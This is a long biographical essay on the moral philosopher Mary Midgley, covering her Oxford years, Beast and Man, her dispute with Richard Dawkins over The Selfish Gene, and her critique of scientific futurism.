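# Mary Midgley (1919–2018): her career as a moral philosopher and critic of scientism

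## Education at Oxford and the years before Newcastle, 1919–1962

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was a British moral philosopher who wrote about human nature, animals, and the claims scientists make outside their own subjects. She published her first book, *Beast and Man*, at fifty-nine and her last a few weeks before she died at ninety-nine. Much of her work attacks scientism and reductionism. Scientism is the view that natural science is the only real source of knowledge, or can answer every serious question, including those about value and meaning. Reductionism is the view that the behaviour of a thing's smallest parts fully explains it, so other kinds of explanation are unnecessary. The obituary from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, *Mary Midgley 1919-2018*, points out that she treated such doctrines as part of a wider culture, with effects well beyond universities. She wrote plainly and was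 funny. Christman (2019), in *Mary Midgley, 1919–2018*, admires her concision and quotes her reply, "Actually only machines are machines," to Descartes's view that animals were machines.

She was born Mary Scrutton, the daughter of a clergyman. Prospect's *Looking at the world as a whole* (2018), which draws on an interview from her last weeks, gives her birthday as 13 September, though some obituaries print the 3rd. She went to school at Downe House, which opened in Charles Darwin's former home in Kent in 1907. The Prospect article wrongly places the school there in her time; according to Downe House's *Our history*, it moved to Cold Ash in Berkshire in 1922, ten years before she arrived. She came across Plato in the library and chose to read Classics at Oxford partly because the course included philosophy.

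In March 1938, while visiting Austria before university, Midgley witnessed the German takeover, including the arrest of her Jewish host. That autumn she entered Somerville, then a women's college, to study Mods and Greats, a degree that began with Greek and Latin literature and moved on to ancient history and philosophy. She took a first in 1942.

### Logical positivism and the four friends

Logical positivism is the doctrine that a statement has factual meaning only if it is true by definition or can be checked by observation. A. J. Ayer, an Oxford philosopher in his twenties, brought it to a large English readership with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936).

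On Ayer's account, the sentence "cruelty is wrong" states no fact, because it can't be verified by observation and isn't true by definition. Someone watching a man beat a dog can observe the blows, the dog's cries and the man's enjoyment, but not the wrongness. Nor is the sentence true by definition, if a person can admit that an act is cruel and deny, without contradiction, that it is wrong. (A speaker may build wrongness into the word "cruelty", but then the sentence only reports how that speaker uses the word.) On this view, called emotivism, the speaker is venting disapproval and perhaps hoping to stir up the same feeling in others. Two people who differ over cruelty can still argue about whether the dog felt pain, but once they agree on the facts, there is nothing left for either to be right about. Moral philosophers could go on analysing moral words, but why people feel as they do was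 a question for psychologists.

Accounts differ on how completely this view dominated wartime Oxford. Dyer, in *Mary Midgley (1919-2018)*, describes the whole department as captivated by Ayer. Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman, in *Introduction*, write that two older men, David Ross and H. A. Prichard, still dominated the subject. Ross and Prichard were intuitionists, who held that people grasp moral truths directly, and the subjectivism that came out of logical positivism challenged their position. Neither camp gave much help to a student who wanted to know why cruelty is wrong. Midgley got more from Donald MacKinnon, a theologian and conscientious objector who tutored her and her friend Iris Murdoch, later a novelist and philosopher. Both women credited him with showing them that moral philosophy could be a serious subject.

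Murdoch came to Somerville in the same year as Midgley, and Philippa Foot followed a year later. Elizabeth Anscombe, who was a year ahead of Midgley, was an undergraduate at St Hugh's College and joined Somerville only later, as a research fellow, although Dyer's wording puts all four at Somerville. Midgley got to know her through a mutual friend. The four worked together on ethics mainly after the war. Between 1946 and 1950 Midgley regularly visited Foot's house in Oxford, often with Murdoch and Anscombe, and she recalled that there "we all hammered out our various thoughts" on what was wrong with Oxford moral philosophy. Anscombe was by then working with Ludwig Wittgenstein, and showed Midgley parts of what became his *Philosophical Investigations*.

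The four friends had a new opponent in R. M. Hare, who treated moral judgements as prescriptions, or orders that a person lays down for everyone. In *A Golden Manifesto, Part II*, Midgley places this theory in the early 1940s, when the four first took up ethics. That is too early, since Hare's *The Language of Morals* appeared in 1952. But Hare did share Ayer's assumption that no set of facts can settle a question of value, and the four friends rejected it.

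Foot asked whether a speaker can call just anything good. Suppose somebody takes pride in clasping one hand on top of the other three times an hour. Nobody can make sense of this without hearing more, such as that he is ill and the movement is an achievement, or that the gesture defies a government. A background of facts about harm, benefit and importance makes "good" intelligible, and the speaker cannot choose those facts. In Anscombe's example, a customer orders potatoes, and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill. Those facts amount to a debt, which the customer ought to pay.

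Hare's reply to arguments of this type was that promising is a game whose rules bind only those who choose to play. Buying on credit looks much the same. Midgley answered in her 1974 paper "The Game Game" that nobody can opt out of promising and leave the rest of human life as it was. This rebuts the claim that promising is optional, but it does not show that every duty follows from facts as easily as the duty to pay for the potatoes, where an institution already ties delivery to payment.

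Murdoch challenged a different assumption, that morality concerns only outward acts. In her best-known example, a mother-in-law behaves impeccably to her son's wife while privately thinking her common. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and comes to see the young woman as fresh and spontaneous. Her conduct never changes, yet Murdoch thought she had done real moral work. In *A Golden Manifesto*, Midgley defends the example at length and adds that most moral thinking is more like this than like a dramatic choice between two actions.

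The four disagreed on some points. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Anscombe proposed giving up the word "moral", which she thought had lost its sense when people lost their belief in a divine lawgiver. Midgley saw no use in changing a word while people still needed it for the same purpose. If rat-catchers are renamed "rodent officers", she wrote, the new name will soon need replacing too. She suggested that "moral" is the superlative of "serious". Murdoch stressed that moral effort is private, but Midgley wanted to connect the inner life to the outer one, and argued that people can educate their feelings and motives as well as their vision. Midgley also looked to biologists for evidence, while Anscombe went no further into biology than comparing the virtues a human being "has" with the number of teeth the species has. Much of this was published only from the 1950s to the 1970s, so it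 is hard to say how much of it the friends had worked out in Foot's living room.

### Why these women flourished

On 29 November 2013 *The Guardian* printed a letter from Midgley, "The golden age of female philosophy", replying to a column by the philosopher Jo Wolff. Leiter Reports' *More on women in philosophy* (2013) reprinted it for discussion. Midgley wrote that her wartime group had done so well because "there were fewer men about then". She blamed a style of philosophy rather than men as such. In her view, this style comes from "encouraging a lot of clever young men to compete in winning arguments", who then build games out of simple oppositions until nobody else can follow them. The men left in the small wartime classes had little taste for this. In Times Higher Education's *Mary Midgley* she described them as mostly conscientious objectors, disabled men and candidates for ordination.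 *A Golden Manifesto* (2016) adds that only some students are mad about competition, but they make the most noise and are the most likely to rise in academic careers.

All four women arrived at Oxford between 1937 and 1939, so the war had little to do with their getting there, but it changed their classes and who taught them. Eduard Fraenkel, whose class on Aeschylus's *Agamemnon* Midgley and Murdoch attended, was a refugee scholar. Heinz Cassirer, who taught Kant to Midgley, Murdoch and Foot, came from a family that the Nazis had driven out of Germany. Unusual teachers could explain the group's seriousness about ethics at least as well as quiet male classmates could. The women encountered both at once, and four lives are too few to separate the two influences.

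Jobs also mattered. Anscombe, Foot and Murdoch all had Oxford posts by 1950, when the women's colleges hired women but the men's colleges did not elect them as fellows. Midgley had attended the same classes, but she left Oxford and did not publish a book for almost thirty years.

Several contributors to Leiter Reports doubted that these women were as gentle as the letter implies. One, a former student of Foot and Anscombe, remembered Foot rebuking Anscombe for turning her back on a speaker who was replying to her, but also recalled both women helping others work out the best version of an idea. Others pointed out that *The Guardian* had once called Midgley herself perhaps "the most frightening philosopher in the country". If her complaint was about manners, these stories weaken it. Another contributor took her to be objecting to made-up puzzles that people argue over in order to win. That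 is closer to what she wrote in 2016, though in the letter she also complains of philosophers "putting each other down". A study by Adelberg and Thompson, also cited in the discussion, found that women on an introductory course did not think the classes too combative. This is some evidence against aggression as the reason women leave philosophy now, but it tells us little about who was heard in 1941.

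In *Does philosophy have a problem with women?*, Baggini suspects, more simply, that philosophers fail to notice their own bias because they believe only the argument counts. On that view, the women were heard in wartime because fewer men were there to be heard first, whatever anyone's style of argument. Midgley came close to saying this when she wrote that normally "a lot of good female thinking is wasted because it simply doesn't get heard". This explanation is easier to believe, since it needs no theory about how young men argue.

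### Plotinus, Reading and journalism

Midgley did war work before starting a doctorate. Archives Hub's *Mary and Geoff Midgley Papers* lists the Ministry of Production, teaching at Downe House and Bedford School, and a spell in Oxford with the classicist Gilbert Murray, whose secretary she became in 1945. In 1947 she began her doctorate on the view of the soul held by Plotinus, the third-century philosopher who built a system out of Plato's thought. E. R. Dodds supervised her.

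Midgley never finished her doctoral thesis. In *Crosscurrent*, a 2013 interview, she told Jenkins that she had not realised how much grammatical and philological grind it involved. Times Higher Education also mentions a shy supervisor who gave her too little support. In a *Guardian* article, "Proud Not to Be a Doctor", she called herself lucky to have missed the degree. She argued that doctoral training shows people how to handle difficult arguments but does not help them grasp the large questions from which those arguments arose. In *So many unmarried men*, Robson interprets her missing the degree as an escape from the narrowness of 1940s Oxford. Yet Midgley also told Jenkins that the thesis was one of her wasted opportunities.

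She lectured at Reading University from 1949 to 1950, then married Geoff Midgley, a philosopher with a post at Newcastle, and moved there. They had three sons. She had no university job for the next twelve years, but under the name Mary Scrutton she reviewed novels for the *New Statesman*, wrote for *The Twentieth Century* and gave talks on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow radio service. Durham University Library's *Mary and Geoff Midgley Papers* include scripts on Florence Nightingale, on Beatrice Webb's diaries and, in January 1953, probably on a book by Dodds, her old supervisor. Dyer writes that by the birth of her third child she had given up everything except reviews of children's books, but the archive also records articles until 1959, an unpublished novel, and a radio talk on Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* in November 1962. In the early 1950s she read Konrad Lorenz's *King Solomon's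 Ring*, which started her interest in ethology, the study of animal behaviour by patient observation, usually in natural conditions.

### "Rings and Books"

In the mid-1950s, Midgley wrote a radio script, *Rings & Books*, that the producer rejected. *Rings & Books* begins by listing Plato, Plotinus, Bacon, Descartes, Spinoza, Leibniz, Hobbes, Locke, Berkeley, Hume and Kant as unmarried, and only Socrates, Aristotle and Hegel as married. Midgley rejects the obvious explanation, that philosophers need to concentrate, because the three married men managed to do so. She argues instead that an adolescent thinker has to withdraw from other people to form his own ideas. Most people then return, and marriage is a typical way of doing so, but the great philosophers stayed away.

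Midgley finds the damage in the theory of knowledge. Descartes, alone by a stove, doubted everything he could until he was certain only of *cogito*, "I think". He had to infer the existence of other people from moving hats and coats. Midgley argues that nobody living closely with a family would have begun there, because for such a person *cogito* would be *cogitamus*, "we think". She asks whether philosophers would have assumed that each person is a closed system if they had been "frequently pregnant and suckling". She concludes that an account of knowledge that women's whole experience contradicts is partial and inadequate.

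Midgley's count of unmarried philosophers is shaky. Bacon married in 1606, and in her memoir she herself lists Berkeley among those who married late, which leaves nine bachelors and five married men. Oxford and Cambridge colleges long required most fellows to be single, so some scholars had to stay unmarried to keep their posts. Bachelorhood also doesn't predict the doctrine she dislikes, since Spinoza and Hume were bachelors and both rejected Descartes's picture of the self. Descartes himself was not quite a hermit. He had a daughter, who died in 1640 at the age of five, the year before his *Meditations* appeared. He later discussed philosophy by letter with Elisabeth of Bohemia. London Review of Books' *How to Think like a Woman* quotes him as saying she was the only person he had found who completely understood his published works.

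The talk also fails to refute Descartes. He asked what entitles people to feel sure of one another, and never denied that they do. A mother's certainty about her child, however strong, is another instance of that feeling, so it doesn't answer his question.

Tucker, writing for the research project Women in Parenthesis, defends the talk against the charge that it only answers arguments with anecdotes. She thinks men who worked in isolation were unlikely to take up anyone else's perspective and likely to mistake their own for the way things are. Robson connects this with later feminist work on how a person's social position affects what they can know, but concedes that Midgley's phrase "normal domestic life" has dated. Many women also never have children. But a theory that treats every person as a closed system should be able to account for pregnancy and the care of infants, and Midgley was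 right that the textbooks did not include this test.

According to Midgley's memoir, the producer, Aniouta Kallin, turned the script down as a "trivial, irrelevant intrusion of domestic matters into intellectual life". Robson calls the rejection a case of epistemic injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for prejudice that shuts people out of making shared knowledge. That may be too strong a claim to base on one side's recollection. Kallin had produced at least three of Midgley's other talks, and this was the only one of her radio essays to be rejected. In 1952 the BBC's magazine, *The Listener*, had printed a talk in which she gave the woman's point of view and mentioned the birth of her son. The BBC evidently accepted domestic life as a subject but objected when she used it to criticise Descartes.

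According to Robson and the Durham catalogue, the talk was never broadcast. The catalogue's source is the memoir, published in 2005. Dyer reports that the BBC broadcast the talk in October 2018, six days after Midgley's death.

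## Newcastle University and Beast and Man, 1962–1983

Midgley returned to university teaching in her husband's department at Newcastle in either 1962 or 1964, depending on the account. Kelly (1995), in *Between beast and man*, says only that she taught part-time from the mid-1960s. A few hours of teaching in 1962 may have grown into a regular post by 1964, but that is a guess. She rose to senior lecturer and retired in 1980, some years before the university closed the department.

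By the time she started, she had been reading about animals for ten years. After Lorenz, she read Niko Tinbergen, who studied gulls, and Jane Goodall, who watched wild chimpanzees in Tanzania. The RSPCA's *Woman, mother, philosopher* quotes her as saying that at home with her sons she also had "animal behaviour going on all around me". Midgley recalled that philosophers in the Oxford of her youth could not mention human nature or animal behaviour. She now tried to fit the two subjects together.

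In 1969 Midgley taught a course called "The nature of man" for Newcastle's Department of Adult Education, combining ethology with moral philosophy and moral theology. According to Archives Hub, her notes from that time cover Rousseau and Ashley Montagu, an anthropologist who held that people have no instincts. In 1973 the journal *Philosophy* published her article *The Concept of Beastliness*. Max Black, a philosopher at Cornell University, invited her to discuss it with a group there that studied science, technology and society. She later said that Cornell's own philosophy department "didn't wish to know" about it. Cornell University Press then asked her for a book.

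The sources give slightly inconsistent dates for what followed. Robson (2023), in *Mary Midgley's Beast and man*, writes that Midgley submitted a manuscript in 1975. The archive catalogue dates the Cornell seminars to about 1976 and says that she wrote the book mainly that year. The catalogue may be referring to the rewriting, but its dates still place the seminars after the manuscript that supposedly came out of them.

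Midgley had to rewrite *Beast and Man* because of the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson, whose *Sociobiology* appeared in 1975. Sociobiology is the attempt to explain social behaviour, including human behaviour, by natural selection. Its central puzzle is altruism. If a habit leads an animal to lose its life or its food, animals without the habit should leave more young, and the habit should disappear. W. D. Hamilton had worked out a solution, which biologists call kin selection. Relatives share genes, so a gene that leads an animal to help its relatives can spread through them even when the helper dies. Wilson extended this reasoning to people, and critics accused him of genetic determinism.

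Midgley's first manuscript did not mention any of this. Her editor asked her to "put in the sociobiology", a word that was new to her, and she added three chapters. She agreed with Wilson that people should be studied alongside other species, but complained that he wanted to use biology alone, leaving out what creatures feel and want. She later thought these chapters had helped to sell the book but distracted readers from its main subject. Cornell published *Beast and Man* in 1978, and Harvester Press brought it out in Britain a year later.

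### The argument of *Beast and Man*

The book begins, "We are not just rather like animals; we are animals." Midgley had already used this sentence in a 1973 article, and the first chapters follow the course of that article.

Two groups of thinkers denied that people have an inherited nature. Behaviourist psychologists, and many sociologists, held that a baby is infinitely plastic and that its society forms it completely. Jean-Paul Sartre and other existentialists held that each person makes himself by choosing. Midgley thought the first view was false, though she understood why progressive people liked it, since racists and fascists had used "human nature" to justify oppression. She asked who started culture if it explains everything people do, and why people so often resist what everyone around them teaches. Healthy children of eighteen months, for instance, climb the furniture, play with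 fire and chase the ducks, whatever anybody does to stop them.

She then imagines a visitor from Alpha Centauri who asks a sociologist called Jones why human beings slaughter one another. Jones blames cultural conditioning. The visitor replies that people must then do it reluctantly and with obvious boredom, like churchgoers who are not religious, and asks to see films of them killing in this way. The joke counts against the view that conditioning can instil any habit equally well. It doesn't prove that killing itself is inherited, because people also follow football teams with enthusiasm, and no one is born supporting a particular team. Midgley could answer that supporters draw on an inherited taste for taking sides, and most of her claims about human nature concern general tendencies of this kind.

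Midgley also did not think that an inherited nature threatens freedom. She wrote that knowing she had a naturally bad temper helped her control it, by forcing her to distinguish peevishness from moral indignation.

The opposite mistake is to admit that people have an animal nature but picture it as a monster. Plato describes a wild beast in the soul that wakes in dreams and will commit even incest and murder. Nietzsche, who approved of the beast, calls on a lion to break the chains of convention. Midgley replies that no animal is like this. The field studies she had read described wolves that pair for life, look after their cubs, greet one another with ceremony and stop fighting when the loser submits. She had also read a popular author who described how people in medieval France flayed wolves alive, and who excused the people because wolves are themselves cruel. She thought people had attributed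 their own cruelty to an imaginary animal. They then saw no point in studying their real motives, because they thought their animal nature was a chaos that could only be suppressed.

Midgley slightly idealises wolves. Biologists have since found that packs often kill wolves from neighbouring packs, and in 1974 the chimpanzees Jane Goodall was studying began a series of attacks that destroyed a neighbouring group. These findings weaken Midgley's suggestion that humans are probably more savage to their own kind than any other mammal. But they do not support Plato's picture of the beast as purely savage, because chimpanzees that kill their neighbours also groom their friends.

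Animals inherit instincts that differ in how much they leave to learning. A closed instinct is a routine that the genes fix in detail. A weaver-bird raised without seeing another still builds the nest of its species. An open instinct is a general tendency that the animal completes by learning. Kittens hunt without any example, and well-fed cats go on hunting, so hunting is more than a way to get food. But a cat improves with practice, invents new moves and picks up others from other cats. Its hunting is both innate and learned, so it makes no sense to ask which it "really" is. Closed and open instincts lie at the ends of a scale, and Midgley doubted that any instinct is completely closed, since even a weaver-bird has to adapt to its branch.

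Midgley argues that behaviourists who deny that people have instincts are thinking only of closed ones, such as a spider's instinct to spin a web. People don't inherit such fixed behaviour, but they do form families, quarrel over boundaries, show off, dance and talk. In her phrase, quoted in The Spectator's review of the book (1979), they have "strong, innate, general desires and interests". On this view, culture is part of human nature because these open instincts need a culture to complete them.

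A tendency as general as this may explain nothing, since one could posit an instinct for whatever people do, whether they fight or make peace. Midgley relied on the methods of ethology to avoid this problem. Tinbergen noticed that herring gulls that meet at the border of their territories often turn aside and pull up grass. The movement resembles nest-building, but the gulls don't use the grass, and the same encounters often lead to fights. An ethologist may suppose that the gull is taking out its anger on the grass, but accepts this only after comparing many other cases in which an animal caught between fear and aggression does something apparently irrelevant. In 1973 Midgley offered nothing so careful about human beings. Her case that people have a nature is stronger than her case for any particular part of it.

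When a creature has many motives, some of them conflict. Midgley supposes that early humans had real but weak inhibitions against killing, so they did horrible things and felt remorse afterwards. She suggests that this conflict of feelings was among the things that first made people think. Plato had compared reason to a charioteer who controls two horses, and even the good horse only obeys him. In Midgley's picture, pity and affection can themselves prompt good actions, and we need reason to arrange them.

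Robson explains that *Beast and Man* divides rationality into cleverness and integration. Cleverness is the calculating power that intelligence tests measure. Integration means having a character and a firm order of priorities, and Midgley thought some other animals had it too. A person can very cleverly pursue something that makes no sense as a way to live. Her example in 1973 was the chess champion Bobby Fischer, who seemed to be attempting a life of chess and nothing else. She thought this impossible for a human being, if only because chess needs co-operation.

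Midgley's last step is to draw conclusions about what is good from facts about what people need. "We can and must reason from facts to values", she writes in the book. If children need lasting attachments, then an orphanage that gives each child a new nurse every week is bad, and its director cannot defend it by saying that values are a matter of taste.

The strongest objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that premises stating only what is the case cannot yield a conclusion about what ought to be. The facts about attachment show that the orphanage will hurt the children. To conclude that the director ought to change it, we must add the premise that people ought not to hurt children, which ethology does not supply. Midgley's view of human nature seems to strengthen the objection, because it includes aggression. If natural needs show what is good, an urge to attack one's enemies might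 show that attacking them is good.

Midgley called human nature "simply the raw material for choice" and did not hold that whatever is natural is good. She thought people have to judge a motive, such as aggression, by its place in a person's life as a whole. Someone can work off aggression in chess or a lawsuit, but slaughter conflicts with other parts of the same person's nature, including a horror of bloodshed.

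Midgley answered Hume's objection by denying that there is a gap between facts and values, and she titled one of her papers "The Absence of a Gap between Facts and Values". In the 1973 article she argues that all our practical concepts belong to the vocabulary of a particular species with particular needs. Foot's example of the hand-clasping man supports her. If the director of an orphanage asks why harm to children should count against it at all, it is hard to see what he could still mean by a "good" orphanage. Midgley adds that people can reject some of their natural interests "but not acquire a new set".

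This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that facts have no bearing on values. It helps less when one person's needs conflict with another's. Midgley counts a strong and special affection for our own children among the natural human traits, but other people's children have needs too. Integration may help a parent live without destructive inner conflict, but it does not determine how much that parent owes to strangers.

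Most reviewers welcomed *Beast and Man*, though a few American social scientists did not. Stuart Hampshire, reviewing it in the *London Review of Books*, called her a "judicious and temperate sceptic". Robson suggests that moral philosophers later neglected the book because they took it for science, although it came early in the revival of Aristotle's ethics to which Foot contributed *Natural Goodness* (2001).

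### The dispute over *The Selfish Gene*

Richard Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist, published *The Selfish Gene* in 1976. He argued that bodies die too soon for natural selection to accumulate changes in them, while genes last for ages as copies. A gene that makes a mother feed her young tends to outlast one that makes her neglect them, because the young she feeds are more likely to survive and pass it on. Maternal care therefore spreads, even though the mother gives something up to provide it. Dawkins called genes that succeed in this way selfish.

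J. L. Mackie, an Oxford philosopher who denied that there are objective moral values, recommended the book to his colleagues. In *The Law of the Jungle*, Mackie (1978) retold Dawkins's story of imaginary birds that cannot reach the dangerous ticks on their own heads. Suckers groom any bird that needs it. Cheats accept grooming but never return it. Grudgers groom strangers and birds that have groomed them, but never again help a bird that has cheated them. Where there are only suckers and cheats, the cheats save time and take over, even if the ticks then kill them all. Where there are enough grudgers, the cheats run out of suckers and die out. Mackie added that if the birds lived in isolated groups, the groups of cheats would perish and grudgers would recolonise their land. Natural selection would then be acting on groups, which Dawkins had argued it does not do.

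Mackie also wrote that a grudger "is rather like you and me". Socrates and Jesus, he said, told people to return good for evil and so recommended something like the sucker's strategy, which keeps cheats in business. He thought this seemed to support Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality, but he cautioned that there is no simple step from "is" to "ought", and that people cannot just apply conclusions from such models to themselves.

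In *Gene-juggling* (1979), Midgley attacked Dawkins more than Mackie. Genes can no more be selfish, she wrote, than "atoms can be jealous, elephants abstract or biscuits teleological". She took Dawkins's central point to be that human emotions are exclusively self-interested. Because animals plainly care for others, she argued, he had moved the selfishness into the genes and then read it back into people. She accepted that scientists need metaphors, but said they must prune a metaphor before using it as a model. Biologists who speak of "mechanisms", for example, have dropped the idea of a maker. She argued that Dawkins had to drop the idea of motive, and that without it he could not infer that people are selfish from the claim that genes are.

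Midgley then attacked Dawkins's bird example and his genetics. She argued that no real animal grooms all comers or keeps track of favours as a "grudger" does. She cited Goodall's account of a chimpanzee called Flo who, with her hand dripping blood, ran after the male who had attacked her until he patted her head and pressed his lips to her brow. Midgley also thought talk of a "grudger gene" absurd, because many genes contribute to any piece of behaviour and most genes have several effects. In a final footnote she explained that she had not attended to Dawkins before, "thinking it unnecessary to break a butterfly upon a wheel".

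Dawkins replied at length in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981), complaining of Midgley's "transparent spite". He wrote that biologists define selfishness by its effects. An entity is altruistic if its behaviour raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfish if its behaviour does the opposite. An oak that grew fewer leaves than was best for it, letting light through to nearby saplings, would be altruistic in this sense, though it has no feelings. Mackie also replied, in *Genes and Egoism* (1981), which appeared in the same issue.

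In evolution, survival matters because it leads to reproduction, so what counts in the end is how many copies of its genes a creature leaves. If a bird flies at a hawk to draw it away from her chicks, and does so out of concern for them, she is unselfish in the everyday sense. She is also altruistic by Dawkins's definition, because she lowers her own chances of survival and raises theirs. The gene that inclines her to do it is "selfish" because copies of it probably survive in the chicks, but that doesn't make her concern for them any less real.

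Dawkins was right that Midgley had misread his main argument. He had defined his terms on the fourth and fifth pages of *The Selfish Gene* and said that the psychology of motives did not concern him. Parental care, which she used as evidence against him, was one of the things his theory explained best. She accused him of telling people that they are "essentially Chicago gangsters", but the gangsters in the book stand for genes. Dawkins compared a gene that has lasted for millions of years among rivals to a person who has prospered for years among gangsters, since both probably have certain qualities.

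Dawkins also had good answers on the biology. Returning favours requires no calculation. Large fish, for example, go back to the same place to have small fish pick off their parasites, and they usually let the cleaners swim away, because a reliable cleaner is worth more than one meal. A gene "for" brown eyes need not produce brown eyes by itself, but only make the difference between brown and another colour when everything else is the same. Dawkins compared it to one word in a cake recipe. No crumb corresponds to that word, yet changing it may change the whole cake. He also pointed out that *Beast and Man* criticises "the selfish gene" without mentioning his book, and credits the concept to Wilson.

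In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for her impatient tone, writing that "one should not lose one's temper". She praised Dawkins's explanations of biology, which she reckoned made up about half of his book. She kept her basic objections but now put more weight on his choice of the word "selfish". She argued that a word's technical sense ought to be part of its ordinary meaning, but the biologists' definition of "selfish" leaves out motive, which the word ordinarily describes. She suggested "self-preserving" or "self-replicating" instead. Dawkins had pointed out that physicists speak of particles with "charm". She replied that nobody could take those statements in the old sense, whereas statements about selfishness in the new sense often sound like familiar remarks about people.

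She feared that such language encouraged social Darwinism, the belief that evolution justifies a society in which the weakest are left to fail. One of her examples is a conversation between Youmans, an American follower of the philosopher Herbert Spencer, and the reformer Henry George. Youmans denounced corruption in New York. When George asked what he was going to do about it, Youmans said they could only wait for evolution, perhaps for four or five thousand years.

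Her best evidence comes from Dawkins's first chapter, just before he defines his terms. "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish," he writes. That sentence is about people, and if "selfish" has its technical sense, it gives no reason to teach them generosity, since an act's effect on survival doesn't show whether a child is generous. It also contradicts the argument of the book, in which selfish genes often produce altruistic animals. Near the end of the book, Dawkins says that pure, disinterested altruism "has no place in nature". By his own definition nature is full of altruism, so he must mean altruism of motive, which he had said the book was not about. Midgley was right about this, and Dawkins eventually conceded much of it. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition (2006), he called "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to delete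 the sentence mentally.

Her charge of fatalism is weaker. Dawkins called people "robot vehicles blindly programmed" to preserve their genes, and insisted that this was literally true. Midgley thought this description would persuade readers that they were helpless. But he had also written that people can rebel against their genes, and she granted that his next book, *The Extended Phenotype*, explained the difference between determinism and fatalism well. She still asked who could rebel if genes and culture had made everything in us. Her own answer in 1973 was that education uses one part of our nature to control another, and Dawkins could say the same without contradicting his biology.

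Later judgements have gone against her reading of Dawkins. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, an article about his critics, calls her perhaps the most notorious of those in the humanities and concludes that she misread him, citing Andrew Brown, a writer usually sympathetic to her. John Maynard Smith, a biologist whose work she had praised, contradicted her claim that *The Selfish Gene* had almost nothing original in it. Reviewing *The Extended Phenotype* in the *London Review of Books*, he wrote that the earlier book had made an original contribution to biology, although it reported no new facts and contained no mathematics. He said it offered "a new world view", which lends some support to Midgley's claim that it was more than a neutral textbook.

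The bad feeling between Midgley and Dawkins lasted. In the second edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1989), Dawkins called her first article "highly intemperate and vicious". Twenty years later *The Guardian* printed a piece by Midgley under the claim that he had gone further than Hobbes and "ended up ludicrously wrong". RE:ONLINE's *Saving Darwin from Dawkins* summarises her view in those years: human beings are made to live with one another and within an ecosystem. She developed this view in *The Solitary Self: Darwin and the Selfish Gene* (2010), which used Darwin's ideas to argue against Dawkins. Darwin had traced conscience to the conflict between lasting social instincts and stronger but briefer desires, which is close to what she had said about remorse in 1973.

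## From human nature to the criticism of scientific futurism, 1985–2018

*Beast and Man* described people as social animals whose needs belong together in one way of life. After she retired, Midgley turned to criticizing scientists who predicted that evolution, space settlement or intelligent machines would perfect humanity, replace it or make it immortal. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal had set the pattern in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), where people leave the Earth and exchange their bodies for rigid cylinders that keep their brains alive. If Midgley was right about human nature, such a future would not obviously fulfil anyone. A brain in a cylinder could do physics, but it would lack most of the things that make people want to live longer.

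Bernal could reply that the people in the cylinders would come to want different things, and *Beast and Man* does not rule that out. But a person living now, with the old needs, would still want a reason to work for those future people's happiness, and Midgley thought futurists rarely gave one.

### Omega man and the escalator

*Evolution as a Religion* (1985) is mostly about biologists. Midgley had noticed that sober scientific books often end with a chapter of prophecy. The short article version, also titled *Evolution as a Religion* (1987), takes as its main example *Genesis on Planet Earth* (1979), a book on the chemical origins of life by the molecular biologist William Day. In his last chapter, Day predicts that humanity will split into several species, including "Omega man", whose powers we can no more imagine than the first complex cells could have imagined our world. Day reasons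 that the major steps in evolution have come at shorter and shorter intervals, so the next may be less than 10,000 years away. Ordinary evolution is too slow to produce Omega man in that time, so Day concludes that "Man will make him."

Midgley called this picture of evolution an escalator, rising steadily from lifeless matter to humanity and then to something higher. She traced it to the French naturalist Lamarck and to Herbert Spencer. One of Spencer's followers boasted that the theory covered everything "from gas to genius". Darwin distrusted the idea, and in his own theory species branch like a bush. Books & Culture notes that Midgley dedicated the book "To the Memory of Charles Darwin Who Did Not Say These Things".

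Natural selection has no upward direction because it depends only on which individuals leave more young in their present surroundings. In a dark cave, eyes are useless and take energy to grow, so fish with smaller eyes do better, and over many generations the population goes blind. A large brain also uses a great deal of energy, so intelligence spreads only where its benefits outweigh that burden. Most living things have never had a brain. The most complex creatures alive today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago, but this doesn't mean that complexity must keep increasing.

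Darwin was less consistent than the dedication implies. Near the end of *On the Origin of Species* he wrote that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection". Citing *The Descent of Man* in particular, the philosopher Anthony O'Hear argues that Midgley cleared Darwin too easily of social Darwinism. In that book Darwin worried that vaccination and poor relief allowed weak people to have children, though he also thought refusing them help would damage the noblest part of our nature. Midgley's argument against the escalator still holds, because it depends on how natural selection works rather than on Darwin being right about everything.

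Day's step from evolution to engineering creates another difficulty. If people are going to make Omega man, they have to decide whether to make him, which they can't settle by pointing to a trend, and what he should be like. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had written that the main obstacle to making supermen was ignorance of their biochemistry. Midgley replied that nobody had said what a superman was. She asked whether the laboratory should produce a "supereinstein", a "superbuddha" or some common factor "designed by a committee", and also asked, "Where do the superwomen come in?"

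Futurists usually assumed that the successor should simply be more intelligent. Midgley objected that they were treating intelligence as a single quantity because intelligence tests give a single score. She argued that when people call someone intelligent, they usually have in mind imagination, good sense and "decent aims" as well as cleverness, and that clever people "can be just as weak and just as wicked as stupid ones".

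She was less convincing on the biology. She wrote that intelligence, like speed in racehorses, does not come as a single genetic package, and that as a distinct heritable characteristic it is "a non-starter". But breeders selected racehorses for speed long before anyone knew about genes, and scores on intelligence tests are partly heritable, through thousands of genes with small effects. Midgley also found the idea of "the lesser designing the greater" incoherent, and asked whether a child could invent an adult. Yet in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, whom none of its programmers could have beaten. She was more convincing when she said that designers put their own faults into their work. We can predict the faults of a superman designed in an earlier century, and one designed in ours would have different faults.

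Midgley's general complaint was that these writers mixed up predictions, which need evidence about what will happen, with ideals, which need reasons for thinking an outcome good. E. O. Wilson, in the last chapter of *Sociobiology*, looked forward to a "genetically accurate and hence completely fair code of ethics". Even if neurobiologists could explain every moral feeling, they would not have shown which feelings are fair.

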